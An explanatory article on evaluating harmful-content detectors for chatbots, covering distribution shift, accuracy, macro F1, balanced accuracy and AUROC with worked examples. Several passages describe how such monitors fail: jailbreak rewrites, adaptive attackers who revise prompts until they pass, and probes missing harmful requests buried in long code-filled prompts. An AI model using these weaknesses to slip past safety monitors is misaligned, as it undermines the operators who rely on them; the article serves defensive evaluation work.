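# Distribution shift in harmful-content classifiers: what accuracy, macro F1 and AUROC each reveal

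## What does a harmful-content classifier do, and how is it usually tested?

A harmful-content classifier, or detector, is a program that reads text and labels it harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots run detectors on what users type, and often on what the chatbot writes back, because a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of detectors from the Qwen team. Their policy covers violence, other crime, sexual content, personal data, self-harm and several more categories. It also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a model's safety rules.

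Detectors often score above 95% on test prompts from the same sources as their training data but miss many harmful prompts from other sources. A difference between the training data and later data is called distribution shift.

### From prompt to decision

Most detectors do not produce a yes or a no directly. They compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the prompt is more likely to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores above it. If s(x) is the score of prompt x and τ is the threshold, the rule is:

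decision(x) = 1 (flag) if s(x) > τ, and 0 (let through) otherwise.

The operator then decides how the system handles a flagged prompt. The system can block it, steer the chatbot towards a safe answer, or send the prompt to a slower, more capable model for a second check.

A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also stops more harmless ones, so setting the threshold means deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and it then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gave each kind of mistake an explicit weight. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed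 attack, because almost every user is harmless. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity counted much less than either.

Both teams chose the threshold on validation data, which developers keep separate from the training data for such choices. The threshold, like the scoring, therefore depends on a particular set of prompts, and either can work less well when the prompts change.

### Three kinds of detector

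A fine-tuned text classifier starts as a small, general language model such as BERT or DeBERTa, which developers train further on labelled prompts until it gives a usable score. For *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an IBM comparison of 15 defences, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained three such detectors. They also trained a random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees and here used only the individual words and punctuation marks in a prompt. Fine-tuned classifiers appeal mainly because they are small. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with results competitive with those of models with 23 to 90 times as many parameters.

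A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to detect harmful content. An early example is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built from a model with seven billion parameters. Its input is a list of forbidden categories followed by the conversation, and its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as the score. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. Guard models usually do two jobs, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes as prompt moderation (is the request unsafe?) and response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?).

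Many users of guard models read only the word the model outputs and ignore its probability. Without the probability, they have no threshold to adjust and can't calculate AUROC, which measures how well scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Zizzo and colleagues give no AUROC for Llama Guard 2.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds up the products, and averages the result over the whole prompt. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would use for the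 same job, and their findings fed into the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But a probe needs access to the inside of the model, which customers of a closed service don't have, as Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every decision has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a test set of 1,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful.

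| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

- The **detection rate**, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The **false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
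- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all prompts that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 93.5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

The detection rate uses only the top row of the table and the false-alarm rate only the bottom row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on prevalence. Suppose the same detector runs at the same two rates on 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It still catches 80 of them but now raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops from 64% to 14% even though the detector is no worse.

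### The usual test, and what it leaves out

Six public datasets come up again and again in this field:

- **AdvBench** consists of 520 harmful requests written as plain instructions, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026).
- **HarmBench** sorts harmful requests into seven categories by topic and four by function. The version that Fomin used has 400 prompts, all harmful.
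- **WildJailbreak** takes plain harmful requests and rewrites each with two to seven jailbreak tactics. Its evaluation set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.
- **ToxicChat**, from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, contains 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7.1% are toxic.
- **WildChat**, from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, contains about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of the user turns, and both flagged 3.73%.
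- **Dolly** contains about 15,000 everyday instructions and questions written by experts, and researchers use it as a source of harmless prompts.

Developers usually pool several such datasets, shuffle the examples and hold out a random part for testing. Inan and colleagues randomly split a single dataset of 13,997 examples 3:1 between training and evaluation. Zizzo and colleagues used 80% of each of 18 datasets for training and 20% for testing. These are in-distribution tests, because the training and test examples come from the same sources.

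A random split stops a detector from passing by memorising individual prompts, but the test prompts still resemble the training prompts. If a developer splits AdvBench three to one, 130 of its prompts go into the test set and the other 390 stay in the training set, with the same phrasing and range of subjects. Deleting duplicates, as Zizzo and colleagues did, still leaves similar prompts in both sets. Fomin measured similarity across 18 datasets by comparing text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The average similarity was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets.

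The resemblance is a bigger problem because many datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. AdvBench is all harmful, and Dolly is all harmless. Such single-class datasets make up 11 of the 17 in Fomin's main comparison. A detector trained on AdvBench and Dolly could pass a random-split test by distinguishing the two datasets' styles, without learning to recognize harmful content.

An out-of-distribution test uses only sources that are absent from training. Zizzo and colleagues held out nine whole datasets, including Dolly and ToxicChat. Fomin used a more systematic version called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), which trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each dataset has been left out once. Kramár and colleagues applied the same idea to the threshold. They set it on validation data whose short harmless prompts included no coding requests,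 then tested it on short harmless prompts that were all coding requests.

A held-out dataset may still resemble the training data. If the datasets were built in the same way, LODO understates the drop in performance that a detector would suffer in real use, as Fomin notes. Zizzo and colleagues separate familiar from unseen sources only for the models they trained themselves, and a downloaded detector may well have been trained on some of the "unseen" datasets.

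### Three ways in which the data can shift

Write x for a prompt and y for its label. A dataset then has a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of prompts, p(y) is the prevalence of harmful prompts, p(y | x) is how a given prompt is labelled, and p(x | y) is the distribution of prompts within the harmful and harmless classes. The factors form two pairs, p(x) with p(y | x) and p(y) with p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the standard kinds of shift by which factor in a pair changes while the other stays fixed.

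**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x), the distribution of prompts, while the rule for labelling them stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to recognise cats and dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. In moderation, a change in prompt length can cause covariate shift. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Such requests are harmful at any length, but the simplest probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. It averages over all tokens, so a few harmful lines barely affect the result among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

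**Label shift** is a change in p(y), the prevalence, while harmful prompts and harmless prompts each look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls it prior probability shift. A developer might train a detector on a pool that is 47% harmful, like Fomin's, and run it on traffic that is 7% harmful, like ToxicChat's. If nothing else changes, the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same while precision and accuracy change. Accuracy can rise even when a detector catches a smaller share of harmful prompts. In the tests by Zizzo and colleagues, 16% of the prompts from familiar sources were harmful, but only 3.5% of those from unseen sources were. The random forest's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9%, although its detection rate fell from 61.8% to 39.6%. This was not a pure label shift, because the harmful prompts were also different, and a change in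 prevalence alone would have left the detection rate roughly the same.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), where the same text receives a different label because the labelling policy is different. The Qwen3Guard models have a middle label, "controversial", for prompts on which reasonable policies differ, and users can count it as harmful or harmless. On the Aegis dataset, the largest model's F1 score is 91.4 if "controversial" counts as harmful and 76.0 if it counts as harmless. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, counting it as harmless gives the higher score, 81.3 compared with 68.8. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so the reversal reflects the datasets' different labelling policies.

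Real dataset changes usually involve several kinds of shift at once. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The two datasets took their prompts from different sources and defined harm differently, although Inan and colleagues put ToxicChat's categories into the model's input to narrow the gap in definitions. Prevalence also fell, from about 48% in the Llama Guard data to about 7% in ToxicChat, which lowers this measure even if the detector scores prompts just as well as before. We cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each change contributed to the drop.

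### Shifted data and adaptive attackers

In an ordinary distribution shift, the new prompts differ because their writers have other habits, topics or languages, and the differences don't depend on the detector. An adaptive attacker keeps revising a prompt until it gets past the detector. A detection rate of 90% on an unseen dataset is therefore a fair guide to performance on similar traffic, but a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

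Jailbreaks can fall into either category. The attacks in WildJailbreak are a fixed set that nobody tuned against the detector under test, so testing on them measures shift. So does testing on a dataset that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming". They first built it with a loop that gave the attacking model feedback on whether each attempt had worked, but switched to a single rewrite without feedback after finding that it did about as well. The probe they selected for further study still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of plain short ones.

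Progress on distribution shift does not protect classifiers against adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem of long prompts, but say their methods do not significantly reduce adaptive attackers' success rate. Fomin also presents LODO as a measure of static shift only, and cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks.

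## What does macro F1 show that accuracy hides?

Accuracy gives every decision the same weight, so the more common class counts for more. In moderation, that is usually the harmless class, so a detector can lose most of its ability to catch harmful prompts while its accuracy barely changes. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes equally, which makes such a loss much easier to see, though it also has faults.

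### Accuracy is a weighted average

Take a test set of N prompts with prevalence π. It contains πN harmful prompts, and the detector correctly flags a share TPR of them. It also contains (1 − π)N harmless prompts, and the detector correctly lets through a share 1 − FPR of those. Adding up the correct decisions and dividing by N gives:

accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR)

Accuracy is an average of the success rates on the two classes, weighted by the size of each class, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026). If 5% of prompts are harmful, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Accuracy then falls by 0.05 percentage points when the detection rate drops by one point, but by 0.95 points, 19 times as much, when the false-alarm rate rises by one point.

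Real traffic is often this imbalanced. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbots, automatic classifiers found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the classifier used. Accuracy is still commonly used, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models mainly by accuracy, with the two error rates as secondary measures.

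### The score for flagging nothing

A detector that never flags anything has detection and false-alarm rates of zero. Its accuracy is 1 − π, or 95% if 5% of prompts are harmful. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this the accuracy paradox. An accuracy figure means little without this baseline, which varies between test sets.

Zizzo and colleagues drew a test set from unseen sources, with 10,327 harmless prompts and 376 malicious ones. A classifier that flagged nothing would have 96.5% accuracy on this set. The guard model Granite Guardian 3.0 caught 94.4% of the malicious prompts, but its accuracy was lower, at 94.8%, because it also flagged some harmless prompts.

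The formula implies that a detector beats the flag-nothing baseline only if π · TPR is greater than (1 − π) · FPR, that is, if it raises more correct flags than false alarms. When harm is rare, useful detectors can easily fail that test. Baygin and colleagues use the same counts as the earlier example, in which a detector caught 80 of the 100 harmful prompts in a set of 10,000 and raised 495 false alarms. That detector's accuracy is 94.9%, against 99.0% for a rule that never flags.

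The baseline also explains why Zizzo and colleagues' random forest was more accurate on unseen sources than on familiar ones. Flagging nothing would have been 83.8% accurate on the familiar test set and 96.5% accurate on the unseen one, so the random forest's lead over the baseline shrank from 10 points to 1.4.

### How macro F1 works

Because the F1 score is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and detection rate when the two differ a lot. A detector therefore can't make up for a very poor detection rate with high precision. Written in counts, the score for the harmful class is:

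F1(harmful) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the harmless class, the correct decisions are the true negatives (TN):

F1(harmless) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two:

macro F1 = ½ · [F1(harmful) + F1(harmless)]

The F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes both depend on the same errors, FP + FN, but these are measured relative to true positives for the harmful class and true negatives for the harmless class. When harmful content is rare, there are few true positives, so a few hundred errors that hardly affect the harmless score can greatly lower the harmful one. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, so it falls by about half as much as the harmful score.

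Suppose a hypothetical detector is tested on 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are harmful. On familiar data, it detects 98% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. After a distribution shift, it detects 20% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
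| Familiar data | 490 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 99.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| After the shift | 100 of 500 | 285 of 9,500 | 93.2% | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Flagging nothing | 0 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | 95.0% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The detector now misses four out of five harmful prompts, but its accuracy has dropped by less than six points. The missed prompts account for 3.9 of those points and the extra false alarms for 1.9. Flagging nothing would give a higher accuracy than the detector's 93.2%, but a reader who saw only that figure might think the detector still worked well. Macro F1 shows the decline more clearly, dropping from 0.95 to 0.60, much closer to the baseline of 0.49.

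A similar thing happened to a detector of harmful replies from AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 3 for this task. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 73.5% both on held-out examples from the paper's own synthetic conversations and on CompanionHarm, a separate set of 1,391 real conversations.

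The published scores and class sizes are enough to reconstruct the counts behind those two figures. The detection rate fell from 74% to 32%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 27% to 8%. Harmless examples made up 38% of the first test set and 70% of CompanionHarm, so the better result on harmless examples cancelled out the much worse result on harmful ones in the accuracy score. Macro F1 over the harmful and harmless classes fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

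Accuracy was also a poor way to compare two detectors on CompanionHarm. Llama Guard 3 without the fine-tuning, but with the same list of harm categories in its input, scored 73.0%, only half a point below the fine-tuned version. But it caught 17% of the harmful examples, about half as many as the fine-tuned version did.

### Macro F1 also changes with prevalence

Developers often choose macro F1 because their classes differ in size. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for content safety, uses it as the main metric for classification "to reduce sensitivity to class imbalance". Macro F1 stops the larger class from dominating the score. But each F1 score includes precision, which depends on prevalence, so macro F1 does too. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Balanced Accuracy*.

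Suppose the invented detector, after the shift, runs on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful. It still catches 20% of harmful prompts (1,000 of 5,000) and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones (150 of 5,000). Accuracy is now 58.5% and macro F1 is 0.51, compared with 93.2% and 0.60 when most prompts were harmless. On familiar data with the same even split, accuracy would be 98.5%. That 40-point drop is easy to notice, so accuracy hides this kind of failure only when harmless prompts dominate the test set.

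Macro F1 fell here because the harmless F1 score dropped from 0.96 to 0.70. The detector let through 4,000 harmful prompts along with 4,850 harmless ones, which lowered the harmless score. The harmful F1 score rose from 0.23 to 0.33.

A good detector's macro F1 usually drops when harmful examples become rarer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results for a guard model on 11,879 examples, 27% of them harmful. The model caught 2,798 harmful examples, missed 364, and raised 607 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 91.8% and a macro F1 of 0.90. If the model kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on traffic that was 5% harmful, its accuracy would rise to 92.8% and its macro F1 would drop to 0.76. Someone comparing only the two macro F1 scores could easily conclude that distribution shift had made the model worse at telling harmful examples from harmless ones.

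### Other limits of macro F1

Macro F1 describes a detector at one threshold. Baygin and colleagues applied five thresholds to the same scores, on a test set of 2,000 cases with 10% positives. Macro F1 calculated from their results ranges from 0.70 to 0.85. The threshold with the highest macro F1 catches 78% of the positives, while the one with the lowest catches 95%. Their example counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold with the best macro F1 the worst of the five. A low macro F1 on new data could mean that the old threshold no longer fits or that the detector can't rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Telling these apart requires a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC.

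*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. One is the formula given above, which the paper calls "averaged F1". The other, "F1 of averages", is the harmonic mean of the precision averaged over classes and the recall averaged over classes. It is never lower than the averaged F1, and equals it only if precision equals recall in every class. The two can differ by up to 0.5.

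One of their examples comes close to that maximum. In moderation terms, a detector flags all 100 harmful prompts in a test set but also 10,000 of the 10,100 harmless ones, so it is wrong on 98% of the prompts. Its averaged F1 is appropriately low at 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.505.

The difference between the two formulas can matter in ordinary cases too. For the invented detector after the shift, both give 0.60 when 5% of prompts are harmful. When half are harmful, the averaged F1 falls to 0.51 while the F1 of averages rises to 0.64. Opitz and Burst recommend the averaged F1, and the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, calculates that version.

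Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, checked 42 papers describing recent classification competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. In one competition, a team built and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used a different formula for macro F1.

Macro F1 makes little sense on a dataset such as HarmBench, whose prompts are all harmful. If the missing harmless class is scored as zero, even a perfect detector cannot get a macro F1 above 0.5.

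Software settings make this worse. By default, scikit-learn averages F1 over the classes that appear in either the true labels or the predictions. If a detector flags all 400 HarmBench prompts, only the harmful class appears, and macro F1 is 1.0. If it misses one prompt, the harmless class enters the average with an F1 of zero, and macro F1 drops to 0.499. If a developer sets the library to include both classes, even the perfect detector gets 0.5, because an absent class scores zero by default.

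When a dataset contains only one class, reporting a single rate is simpler. On an all-harmful dataset π is 1, so accuracy equals the detection rate, and on an all-harmless dataset it equals 1 − FPR. *Yuvion LLM* reports only the FPR for its harmless datasets.

Some developers average F1 over many harm categories instead of just harmful and harmless. Liao and colleagues use 13 harm classes and one safe class. Their 14-class macro F1 fell from 0.68 on their own test set to 0.19 on CompanionHarm, while their two-class macro F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

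The 14-class score also measures whether the detector picks the right category. Flagging a manipulative reply as "control" lowers the F1 scores of both categories, although the mistake wouldn't matter to an operator who blocks every flagged reply. Small categories count as much as large ones, and the safe class makes up only a fourteenth of the score. The score is useful to an operator who handles each kind of harm differently, but it doesn't show how well the detector separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

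### Balanced accuracy and harmful-class F1

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts that the detector lets through:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TPR + (1 − FPR)]

Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is what accuracy would be if the two classes were the same size. For the invented detector, it falls from 0.985 to 0.585 after the shift, whether 5% or 50% of the prompts are harmful.

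Opitz compares metrics by five properties that researchers seem to want when they choose a "macro" metric. Balanced accuracy has all five, macro F1 lacks one, and accuracy has only one:

| Property | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct decision never lowers the score, and an error never raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score can treat errors in different classes differently | No | Yes | Yes |
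| The score is a plain average of class scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score stays the same if only prevalence changes | No | No | Yes |
| Guessing has a known maximum score that depends only on the number of classes | No | Yes | Yes |

Balanced accuracy is also stricter than macro F1 about guessing, because with two classes it is 0.5 whether a classifier flags nothing, flags everything or tosses a coin. In the 5% example, macro F1 is 0.49 for flagging nothing but 0.37 for tossing a coin. *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction* (2019) replaced macro F1 with macro recall and noted that macro recall's baseline is the same for every dataset.

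The choice of metric can change which classifier scores higher. Collot and colleagues, at Meta, compared two classifiers, judge A and judge B, that detect policy violations in chatbots' answers. In their test set of 1,000 answers, 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and judge B caught 57%, but A's false-alarm rate was 15% and B's was 8%. B scored higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

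Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and they have a good argument for their purpose, which is to compare how often different chatbots break the rules. The difference a judge measures between two chatbots' violation rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of TPR − FPR, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks real differences less. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1 and 67.5% for accuracy.

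The argument doesn't directly apply to a filter that blocks prompts. Judge A found 16 more violations than judge B but raised 64 more false alarms, and an operator might reasonably prefer either. Balanced accuracy also leaves out precision. In the example from Baygin and colleagues with 1% positives, the model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, although 86% of its flags are wrong. Someone has to review those flags, or harmless users get blocked.

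Harmful-class F1, which many papers just call F1, includes precision. In the invented example it drops further than macro F1, from 0.90 to 0.23, because it isn't averaged with the harmless class's F1. But it ignores true negatives and depends heavily on prevalence, so even a poor classifier can score well on a test set that is mostly harmful. In the CompanionSafe test set, 62% of the 857 examples are harmful, and flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.76, close to the fine-tuned detector's 0.77.

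## What does AUROC measure, and how does it tell a bad threshold from a bad ranking?

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. It is 1 if every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The calculation doesn't use the operator's threshold, so AUROC can stay high while macro F1 falls sharply. When that happens, the detector may only need a new threshold.

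### Sliding the threshold

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, where it describes the trade-off between hits and false alarms (Fawcett, 2003, *ROC Graphs*). It plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. The threshold starts above the highest score, so that the detector flags nothing, and then drops past one prompt at a time.

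In an invented example, a classifier gives four harmful prompts scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and four harmless prompts scores of 0.55, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Harmful | 25% | 0% |
| 0.55 | Harmless | 25% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Harmless | 25% | 50% |
| 0.30 | Harmful | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | Harmless | 50% | 75% |
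| 0.20 | Harmful | 75% | 75% |
| 0.15 | Harmless | 75% | 100% |
| 0.10 | Harmful | 100% | 100% |

The curve goes up a step for each harmful prompt and right a step for each harmless one. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to the top left corner, then right. Random scores give a curve close to the diagonal, as this detector's scores do.

### The area as a probability

Each harmless prompt adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. With four harmless prompts, each strip is a quarter wide. Its height is the share of harmful prompts that score above that harmless prompt. The four heights are 1/4, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, so the area is:

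¼ · (¼ + ¼ + 2/4 + 3/4) = 7/16 ≈ 0.44

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four harmful and four harmless prompts form 16 pairs, and the harmful prompt has the higher score in seven of them. In general, if x⁺ is a random harmful prompt and x⁻ a random harmless one:

AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ · P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻))

An AUROC of 0.9 means that, ties aside, if you pair each harmful prompt with each harmless one, the detector gives the harmless prompt the higher score in one pair out of ten. It doesn't mean that the detector classifies 90% of prompts correctly.

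### Two detectors at the same threshold

The detector above is Case B. For comparison, Case A is a detector whose scores are all low but in perfect order. Both use a threshold of 0.5.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scores | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Harmless scores | 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.4, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
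| False alarms | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1, harmful | 0 | 0.33 |
| F1, harmless | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.44 |

Accuracy is the same for both cases and macro F1 is higher for Case B, but Case A is much easier to repair. With any threshold from 0.25 up to just below 0.30, the Case A detector makes no mistakes and its macro F1 is 1.0.

Case B has no such threshold, so it is a ranking failure rather than a threshold failure like Case A. The best threshold lies between 0.55 and 0.6, where macro F1 is only 0.56 and the detector still misses three of the four harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch three harmful prompts also flags three of the four harmless ones.

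A threshold can also be too low. Fawcett gives ten scores from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model. The six positives all score above 0.999 and the four negatives score between 0.45 and 0.68, so the ranking is perfect. But a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the negatives, so accuracy is only 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves one error.

### Two changes that leave AUROC the same

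The first is a change in prevalence. The detection rate depends only on the harmful prompts and the false-alarm rate only on the harmless ones, so adding prompts of either kind doesn't move the curve if they resemble the old ones. If every harmless prompt in Case B appeared nine times, 63 of 144 pairs would be in the right order, and AUROC would still be 0.44. But at the 0.5 threshold, accuracy would rise from 50% to 70% and precision would fall from 50% to 10%.

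Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They invented three classifiers of different quality and ran each on sets of 10,000 examples in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, repeating each test 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same at all three prevalences.

AUROC depends on p(x | y) but not on p(y), so a pure label shift cannot lower it, apart from chance variation in small test sets. If AUROC drops on new data, the prompts within the classes or the labelling rules have probably changed.

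*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that AUROC also stays the same under any rescaling of the scores that keeps them in the same order. Adding 0.22 to every score in Case A would lift all the harmful prompts above 0.5 and leave all the harmless ones below it. Macro F1 would go from 0.33 to 1.0, while AUROC would stay at 1.0.

This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run over different ranges, but it also means AUROC ignores calibration. A detector that gives every harmful prompt a 2% probability of harm and every harmless prompt 1% has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only if the rescaling is the same for all prompts. If a shift raises the scores of prompts from one source but not another, the order of prompts across the two sources can change, which can change AUROC.

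### Reading AUROC and macro F1 together

| | High macro F1 | Low macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **High AUROC** | The ranking is good and the threshold fits. | The threshold is in the wrong place, as in Case A, or harmful prompts are very rare. |
| **Low AUROC** | This is unusual, and the calculation may contain a mistake. | The ranking has failed, as in Case B, and a new threshold won't help much. |

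"High" and "low" have no fixed boundaries here. The detector's own results on an in-distribution test are usually the best comparison.

Macro F1 depends on prevalence as well as the threshold, so a low macro F1 with a high AUROC doesn't always mean the threshold is bad. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95. The best possible macro F1 is 0.88 if half the prompts are harmful, but 0.71 if 1% are. A developer can try every threshold on labelled prompts from the new source, and if one of them restores macro F1, the original threshold was the problem.

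The combination of low AUROC and high macro F1 is rare for a mathematical reason. Every harmful prompt that the detector flags scores above every harmless prompt that it lets through, so:

AUROC ≥ TPR · (1 − FPR)

A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.81. A much lower figure suggests an error, such as using the probability of "safe" as the harm score, which reverses the ranking.

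A detector can have both a bad threshold and a bad ranking. A new threshold then recovers part of the lost macro F1, but recovering the rest requires better scores.

### Both classes and a usable score

AUROC is undefined on a single-class dataset such as HarmBench, because the dataset contains no pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. This is a problem for leave-one-dataset-out tests, in which the held-out dataset often has only one class. Fomin reports accuracy for each dataset and one AUROC for the pooled predictions on all 17 datasets.

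AUROC also needs scores with enough different values to form a ranking. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives one point on the ROC graph instead of a curve. If a developer codes the two words as 0 and 1, software will still return an AUROC, but most of the detail is missing. All flagged prompts tie with each other, as do all the unflagged ones, and the formula reduces to:

AUROC = ½ · [TPR + (1 − FPR)]

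This is balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. For the detector with rates of 90% and 10%, it is 0.90, although the AUROC of the underlying scores could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. A published AUROC for a detector that gives only verdicts therefore can't distinguish a bad threshold from a bad ranking.

Reading the probability of a guard model's first word avoids this problem. For a classifier that gives only a label, Fawcett suggests combining several versions and counting their votes. That still leaves many ties, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that plotting programs treat ties differently. Some give half credit, as in the definition above, and others give none.

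### How pooling can hide a failure

When a developer pools several sources, AUROC compares harmful prompts from each source with harmless prompts from every source. The pooled figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (nᵢ⁺ / n⁺) · (nⱼ⁻ / n⁻) · AUROCᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ⁺ is the number of harmful prompts in source i, nⱼ⁻ is the number of harmless prompts in source j, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the totals. AUROCᵢⱼ compares the harmful prompts of source i with the harmless prompts of source j. Only the terms with i = j compare prompts within one source, and their weights are often small.

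For example, suppose a pool contains 500 harmful prompts from one source, 500 harmless prompts from another, and 100 of each kind from a third. The detector gives the first source very high scores and the second very low ones, perhaps because of their style. On the third source, its scores fall in between and are random, so AUROC within that source is 0.5. The pool contains 360,000 harmful-harmless pairs, but only 10,000 lie within the third source. Half of those are in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.986.

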